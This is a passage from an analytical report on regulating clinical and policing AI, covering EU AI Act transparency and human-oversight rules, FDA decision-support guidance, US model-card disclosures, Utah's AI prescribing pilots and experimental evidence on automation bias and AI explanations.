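Device law would require the manufacturer of Helena's software to state that it is for adults with a suspected stroke. Under Article 13, the manufacturer would also have to disclose, for example, any loss of accuracy it knew of on scans from older machines. The radiologist would then have a reason to doubt the "mild" result if the hospital had scanned Helena on an older machine.

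Article 13 requires transparency about the system but does not clearly require an explanation of each result. The instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities for providing information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose system has no such capabilities may have nothing to describe. The article's opening paragraph is stricter, because it requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. But a radiologist could arguably interpret a result of "mild" without knowing why the software produced that result, if the manufacturer defined the word and reported how often the software gets it wrong.

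The deployer is usually the hospital, so the instructions could stay in the purchasing department unless somebody passes them on. Article 13 gives patients and outside researchers no right to see them. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that EU device law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and for devices in Class III, the highest risk class. Most AI devices are in neither group. The EU's public database records whether a device is software, but not whether it uses AI.

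### Software that a clinician can check

American law makes a clinician's ability to check a program part of the test for whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. Since 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The agency's current reading is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of it, software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

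1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads brain scans fails the first criterion, so the FDA regulates it however well it explains itself. The fourth criterion matters mainly for programs that work from patients' records. The guidance gives examples of programs that offer a single recommendation, which the FDA does not intend to regulate if only one option is clinically appropriate. A small change can bring them back under the device rules:

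| The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that | It does regulate one that |
|---|---|
| predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts them for the next 24 hours, or adds genetic data with no established relevance |
| recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
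| drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | analyses the image to produce the findings |

According to the law firm Frier Levitt's summary of the FDA's advice, to meet the fourth criterion the software or its labelling should state the intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

Suppose two programs recommend the same antibiotic for the same patient. One applies a published guideline and shows the rule it used: the patient was in hospital last month, so the usual drug is likely to fail. Her doctor can look up the guideline and check when she was in hospital. The other is a neural network that comes with a readable account of its training and a note that it chose an effective drug in 90 per cent of test cases. The doctor can tell that the network is generally good, but not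 why it chose this drug for this patient.

The network meets the fourth criterion only if "the basis" of a recommendation can mean evidence that the program usually works. The FDA's advice partly supports that reading, since an account of development and validation describes the program as a whole, not the reasons for a particular recommendation. However, the statute exempts software only if its makers do not intend doctors to rely primarily on its recommendations, and a doctor who follows the network because of its record seems to be relying on it in that way. She can still compare its recommendation with her own choice, which is a real check if she could have chosen the drug herself. That check is weakest when the program has found a pattern that doctors do not know about, which is also when it could be most valuable.

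The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency now doubts whether clinicians can independently review software meant for time-critical decisions, though it does not define "time-critical". The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. Both changes make sense because doctors can't use an explanation, however good, if they have no time to read it.

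Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA may want to review it before sale. In effect, the exemption lets the doctor's scrutiny replace the regulator's. That gives manufacturers a reason to attach a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model to make it look checkable. If the explanation misrepresented how the model produced its recommendation, patients would lose the regulator's review, and the doctor still could not check the recommendation's actual basis.

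### Model cards for predictive tools

Doctors often encounter predictive software in electronic health records, where it might flag a patient likely to return to hospital. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record systems. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported that certified systems support care at more than 96 per cent of American hospitals.

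ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools by 31 December 2024, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. These include the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. They must be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. For example, a hospital with mostly elderly patients could learn that the developer had trained a tool on people under 65.

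The duty applies to tools that developers supply as part of a certified record system, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A hospital that buys a separate program may receive nothing similar.

In late December 2025 the government proposed to abolish these disclosures, which it calls "model cards". The proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, one revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows this change taking effect with the final rule, and some others in January 2027. Public comment closed on 27 February 2026. HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August, and the existing duties remain until a final rule removes them.

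Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC wants to remove the cards because, in ONC's view, nobody has demonstrated that they are clinically useful, and because the White House wants less regulation of AI. BHM's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Deregulate Health IT* reports that the whole proposal, including the removal of the cards, would save developers 1.4 million hours of compliance work. BHM also warns that removing the cards would shift responsibility for safe use to the organisations that deploy the algorithms. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. The health department itself had justified HTI-1 by arguing that clinicians needed consistent basic information to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe.

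ONC is right that the evidence is missing, but it proposed removal only a year after the deadline, which left little time to collect any. It may also be judging the cards by whether doctors use them, and a doctor is unlikely to open a description of training data during a consultation. The hospital committee that decides whether to switch a tool on has more time and can compare the description with the hospital's own patients, so a fair test of the cards' usefulness would also look at the committee's decisions.

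### What manufacturers disclose in practice

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a 2025 study, examined the public information on all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by 31 August 2024.

| What the public summaries contained | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 56% of all 903 |
| A statement that the manufacturer did no such study | 218 | 24% of all 903 |
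| Results by sex | 145 | 29% of the 505 |
| Results by age group | 117 | 23% of the 505 |
| A prospective study, which collects new data instead of reusing old records | 41 | 8% of the 505 |
| A randomised study | 12 | 2% of the 505 |

A manufacturer may have given the FDA test results that the public summary omits, so the figures are a better measure of what manufacturers disclose publicly than of how much they test. A hospital choosing a device, however, has to rely largely on the information available to it.

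Public documentation for products sold in Europe is little better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the documentation of 14 radiology products on their intended use, development, ethics, validation and warnings. Vara scored highest, with 60.9 per cent of the available points, and SenseCare Lung scored lowest, with 6.4 per cent. All 14 manufacturers specified what data went in and what result came out, but only seven summarised the method and only five disclosed where the training data came from. For most of these products, a radiologist therefore could not find out from the public documentation whether the training data came from patients like hers.

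### Informed consent

Patients generally get information about medical AI from their doctors, who need informed consent before treating them. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Some American states apply a similar test, while others ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

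None of this settles whether a doctor must tell patients about the use of AI. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools (2025)* observes that doctors do not usually discuss decision-support tools, such as software that reads heart traces, although these affect treatment. It also cites surveys in which 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and 63 per cent strongly wanted to know if their care involved it.

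The surveys suggest that many patients would consider the use of AI significant, but consent law mostly concerns the treatment's risks and alternatives, not everything that shaped the doctor's advice, such as the textbooks she read. Whether patients must be told about AI should depend on what the software did. Helena has little reason to care that a program put her scan in a queue, but she has good reason to care if no doctor looked at it. Alice, the cancer patient who hoped to live until her granddaughter's birth, needed to know that the algorithm behind her doctor's advice maximised quality-adjusted life years, because she might have had a different priority.

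Some states no longer rely on consent law alone. McDermott's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* explains that Utah's AI law required physicians to disclose their use of generative AI prominently and in advance, but not to obtain the patient's consent.

### California's rules on messages and insurance

California has two more specific laws, both in force since January 2025. Assembly Bill 3030 covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must begin with a notice that AI generated it and include instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts messages about appointments or bills and any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

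The second exemption saves a doctor from labelling every letter that AI helped her draft. It also makes the patient's right to know depend on how carefully the doctor read the letter. If she approves fifty letters in ten minutes, her patients may receive unlabelled text that nobody has properly checked.

California's Senate Bill 1120 applies to health insurers that use AI when deciding whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, because only a physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on group data. California law separately requires the insurer to give clear reasons for a refusal, including the criteria and the clinical grounds.

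A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan is therefore better placed than one who receives a labelled AI message. She may not learn that software was involved, since the insurer has to describe its use of AI only in its written policies. But she receives reasons from a professional who is responsible for them, and she can take those reasons to an independent medical review. The duty to give reasons applies to the decision, so the insurer must give them however complicated the model is.

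### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system diagnoses acne and issues each patient's initial prescription for it. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients give informed consent, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. They receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

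State law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals, so the company needed temporary relief from the rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the limits. The system may prescribe only low-risk creams and other topical treatments from an approved list. It must turn away, or refer to a physician, anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Physicians check its work in three stages. The patient numbers below come from the company.

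| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians review at least 10 per cent of cases each month, and every reported side effect or disagreement |

The system can advance only if it agrees with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and the company has written approval from the state.

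Utah relies on review instead of explanation. The safeguards that the Utah office lists include restrictions on medicines, checks by physicians, outside audits and free access to a doctor, but not an explanation of each prescription. A physician in the first stage does not need to know why the system chose azelaic acid, because she can look at the same photographs and decide whether she would have chosen it.

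That is a reasonable arrangement for acne. Doctors know the treatments well, mistakes are rarely dangerous, and patients can see whether their skin improves. However, these checks provide limited assurance. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 89 and 98 per cent. If none of those patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 3 per cent. If the system made five dangerous mistakes in one month of the third stage, a random 10 per cent sample would miss all five about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), although physicians would still review any side effect that a patient reported.

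The target is also easy to meet. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's statement that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. Agreement does not prove that a prescription was right, especially if the physician saw the system's choice before making her own.

The patient also cannot learn from review what her prescription depends on. She needs to know that the system would no longer treat her if she became pregnant two months into treatment. Telling her this in one sentence would be more useful to her than an analysis of how the system interpreted her photographs.

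A human physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, so someone can be held to account. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, but this does not guarantee compensation. In the third stage, the physician may have to answer for a prescription she never saw. Bovens's accountability relation begins with an actor who can explain what it did and why. Unless the system's records showed how it had handled the patient, the physician could say only that the system had met its targets.

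Utah's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. The FDA's guidance suggests that it is a device. Dermatology images count as medical images, so software that analyses a face to treat acne fails the first criterion for exemption. The exemption also covers only recommendations to professionals, but after the first stage the system sends its prescriptions straight to patients. The Utah office says that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

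Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, led to a similar dispute. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The same month Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticised a model of regulation in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance later. The Utah office replies that it and the licensing agency must approve every benchmark, with advice from clinicians.

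About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, and physicians were still approving every renewal. It has since raised the threshold for reducing supervision from 250 completed prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. That answers part of Bressman's criticism, since a good record with blood pressure pills is little evidence of how Doctronic will perform with antidepressants.

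### Ghassemi's case for validation

Utah's approach is close to what some medical researchers recommend. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that present methods cannot usefully explain a decision about an individual patient. They want developers to validate models rigorously, on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. London's comparison of opaque models with drugs leads to much the same policy.

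Their argument is clearest for heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Suppose a program detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray and the map highlights an area of the left lung. The doctor may assume that the program responded to a cloudy patch there, when it may have responded to the outline of the heart or to a texture produced by the X-ray machine. The map shows which area mattered but not which feature of it, so the doctor relies on her own assumption.

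Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also caution against requiring post-hoc explanations. According to HealthExec, they call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the model better. Both groups' arguments still leave room for developers to use explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit systems and catch flaws and biases.

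In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept some of these concerns but reply that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of AI systems. A doctor who knows only that a program is usually right has no way to challenge its output when she suspects it is wrong, so she can only follow it or ignore it.

This is a weakness of validation, but a heat map would not reliably remove it. The doctor needs a warning when her patient differs from the patients the developers tested the program on, or when the image is too poor to trust. She can get much of this from the information covered by Article 13 and the model cards, such as performance by patient group and the limits of the training data. That information describes the system, so the developer can supply it even for a model that nobody can explain.

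Ghassemi and colleagues' proposal depends on manufacturers running validation tests and publishing the results. The public summaries for 398 of the 903 FDA-listed devices reported no clinical performance study, so a hospital that wanted to rely on validation instead of explanation would often have neither.

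## Human oversight as a legal safeguard

Even if a hospital has neither good validation results nor a reliable explanation, its radiologist can look at Helena's scan herself and reject the software's answer. Many laws rely on someone in the radiologist's position. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act specifies in more detail what the human overseer must be able to do.

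### Article 14

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

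The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for Helena's radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that accuracy falls on scans from older machines |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She remembers that she may accept "mild" only because the software produced it |
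| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available | She knows what "mild" means and how to read a heat map |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She records the damage as severe |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | She stops the software if it begins to misread scans |

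These clauses specify what the provider must make possible, but they do not require the radiologist to catch any errors. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains.

The clause on automation bias is the weakest, because people who know about the bias may still be unable to resist it. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect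 ones.

### The two-person check

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes identifying people by their faces from a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. To limit the burden, the recital allows both people to work for the same organisation and one to be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

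A second examiner adds more protection if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two examiners would each accept a false match 30 per cent of the time, roughly the error rate Robert Dillon's complaint gives for professionals. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept it only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). But if both looked at the same dark photograph and the same score of 93, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 30 per cent. The Act requires separate verification but does not expressly forbid the second examiner from seeing the score or the first examiner's conclusion.

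The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty, so the exception could remove the check where people most need it. The rest of Article 14 would still apply, but it would allow a single officer to confirm a match.

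### Clinicians with a biased model

Article 14's reference to interpretation tools reflects a common assumption that an overseer who receives an explanation will catch the software's errors. A radiologist, for example, would have to look at the explanation, understand it, recognise that the software relied on something irrelevant and trust her own judgment enough to overrule it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In an online survey, each participant read up to nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided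 accuracy. Six came with an AI prediction, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that her team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice the fault.

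| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps reduced the accuracy lost to the biased models by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true benefit could be more than half of the accuracy lost, so the study does not prove that explanations are useless. But clinicians who saw a biased model with its explanation still did much worse than they had alone. The Hospitalist notes that an online survey differs from work on a ward and that the participants were younger than average.

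### Later experiments

Other research on heat maps has had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians generally liked heat maps, but that the most rigorous studies were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with AI and 88.5 per cent with AI and heat maps. When an explanation led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

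Written explanations at first seem to do better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with a list of alternatives or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

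Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When the diagnosis and its supporting text were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent without it. The model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not, so slightly better advice may account for some of the gain. The reasoning still had an advantage after one statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant in the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

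The list of alternatives did the most harm, even though such lists are normal medical practice and should encourage doctors to consider other possibilities. When GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list accepted that choice 80 per cent of the time.

Citations might seem safer, because the doctor can read the source herself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians, mostly qualified dermatologists, to answer questions alone and again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer:

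| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the correct answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The figures in the last row come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not randomly assign which sources looked convincing, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the AI had already persuaded them. Still, reading the evidence did not reliably protect physicians from a wrong answer.

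In most of these experiments, explanations seem to persuade people more than they help them tell good advice from bad. Persuasion is useful when the advice is right. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* looked at people without medical training whose first understanding of a radiology report would have been wrong. When the AI advice was correct, 88.9 per cent of their final answers were right with an explanation and 76.4 per cent without one.

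*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, if the explanation of Helena's home care score states that the program subtracted 15 points for a daughter living nearby, a caseworker can phone her and ask. But the radiologist with a heat map still has to read the whole scan to know whether "mild" is right.

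### Police, judges and soldiers

Recent experiments come mainly from medicine, so the evidence on policing consists largely of field observations and known mistakes. Green reports a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged three times as many of the system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges have often erred in the opposite direction. In several places, they frequently overrode a risk program's advice to release defendants. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so the power to override can add bias as well as remove it.

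*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. Facial recognition software had identified her. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes and had never visited North Dakota, but she spent more than five months in jail. The software's manufacturer requires independent corroboration by trained police. The West Fargo police later acknowledged relying on a partner agency's use of AI tools. As in Dillon's case, the force that received the match could have checked it with ordinary police work, without understanding the software.

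*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the armed forces. The review explained automation bias mainly by how people divide their attention. If that is right, soldiers who must watch several screens at once are also vulnerable, and armies that rely on human judgment over the use of force should test that judgment under those conditions. The error rates of doctors answering an unhurried survey cannot show how well soldiers would perform.

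### Green's objection

Green argues that most people cannot do what oversight laws expect of them. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials, then ask the same officials to find the algorithms' mistakes. An example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 per cent of a program's errors but also wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct results:

| Program's errors in 100 cases | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Total after review |
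|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 6.25 |

The same reviewer halves the bad program's errors but increases the good program's. Reviewing the good program could still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more serious than those she adds, for example if she catches missed strokes but orders some unnecessary second scans. Green would say that the government should improve the bad program or stop using it.

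Green's larger complaint is that oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the score must not change the sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may change the sentence, the judge's discretion does not make the score more accurate.

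Green also thinks that oversight moves blame away from the people who choose the technology. After a false match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated better, but thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible.

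Green's claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight is fair, but people do catch some errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians whose first answer was right kept it 64.6 per cent of the time when given wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also found that some clinicians trusted AI too little. Green's complaint about blame does not depend on these rates, since a police chief can blame the officer overseeing the system however many errors officers catch.

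### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people behind it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that was still full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that only "human failures" had turned a minor incident into a major accident, although it also described wider problems at the plant. Managers had known for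 weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

Article 14 could put a radiologist in much the same position. If the hospital gives her two minutes per scan and the software has a fault that nobody has told her about, she is formally free to overrule it but has little chance of knowing when she should. In Bovens's terms, a forum could question and punish her, but she could explain only a small part of what went wrong.

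The crumple zone idea does not excuse every operator. If Dillon's complaint is right, Scott O'Connell had real control over what he left out of the warrant application. Whether an operator is to blame depends on what they knew and could have done, so investigators also need to ask what the vendor and the employer told the operator.

### Training, warnings, time and authority

Training overseers does not necessarily stop them from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against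 84.9 per cent for those whose recommendations contained none. The course may still have reduced the effect of the errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Experience also helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that specialists have gained through experience. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which specialists who had routinely used AI during endoscopies became worse at finding abnormalities without it.

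Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy, which resembles the awareness that Article 14 calls for, as well as an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which part of the warning worked. The gain probably arose because physicians could see from the traffic light which cases to check, whereas with an explanation they would have to work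 that out themselves.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. This takes longer and people find it less convenient, so it will work only if managers allow the time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Overseers must also have real authority to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of staff whose employers measure how many cases they process, and that overseers be trained on cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

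### What a meaningful review would need

Laws that require "meaningful" review rarely define it. Green found that the documents he surveyed called for reviewers to have authority to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to consider all the relevant information, but that none set a standard for judging whether a review was good enough. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the decision is really automated. The rate of agreement is a poor test by itself, because a reviewer could pass it by overruling good results at random.

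A better test would examine the person and the machine together. Before governments adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to run such experiments, publish their justification for using it and obtain democratic approval. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a suitable method, which is to record the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. Chanda and colleagues did this for 736 decisions and found that the AI led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. The rise in average accuracy alone would not have revealed the 23 new errors.

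The right answer in an ordinary case may not emerge until much later, if ever. An organisation can still test its reviewers by planting cases with known errors among the real ones, as long as it removes the planted cases before anyone acts on them. It should also repeat the test under normal time pressure, because reviewers who do well in a quiet laboratory may do badly at the end of a shift.

The reviewer also needs information that the machine did not have. For an arrest, that means evidence independent of the match, which fits a Kentucky judge's view that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest. For Helena, it means asking her about the facts in her file before the city refuses her. The reviewer must be able to change the result and should record the reasons for the decision, so that others can later see whether the reviewer considered the new information or only confirmed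 the score.

Article 14 does not expressly require deployers to prove any of this. A court deciding whether human involvement was meaningful could reasonably ask for such proof, and treat the decision as automated if the organisation has none. If Helena's city planted outdated family details in ten files and its caseworkers corrected only one, a caseworker's signature on the refusal she received should not count as a safeguard.

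## Disclosure to suspects, defendants and courts in policing

A court can make Helena's city reconsider a refusal it cannot justify, but a mistake in a criminal case can put an innocent person in prison. Courts rely mainly on the defence to find such mistakes. Defence lawyers look for weaknesses that the police missed or chose not to mention, so they need the material behind a police summary, which is of limited use to them on its own.

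In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a court or authority could weigh trade secrets against the customer's interests and decide how much she saw. The defence in a criminal case needs more than this, because a judge who reads secret material alone may not notice that it supports an alibi. The judge does not know the defence's case as well as its lawyers do.

A rule on AI evidence can require an explanation of the result, an error rate for the system, or corroboration, meaning other evidence that points to the same person. Each requirement protects the defendant against a different mistake.

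### What a facial recognition match proves

Suppose police search a million photographs with a program that wrongly reports a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons with innocent people. The search will produce about ten false matches. If the program also finds the culprit, about eleven people match, and the chance that any one of them is the culprit is about 1 in 11. An officer who knew only the error rate might think the match almost conclusive.

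Further evidence can change that figure a great deal or hardly at all:

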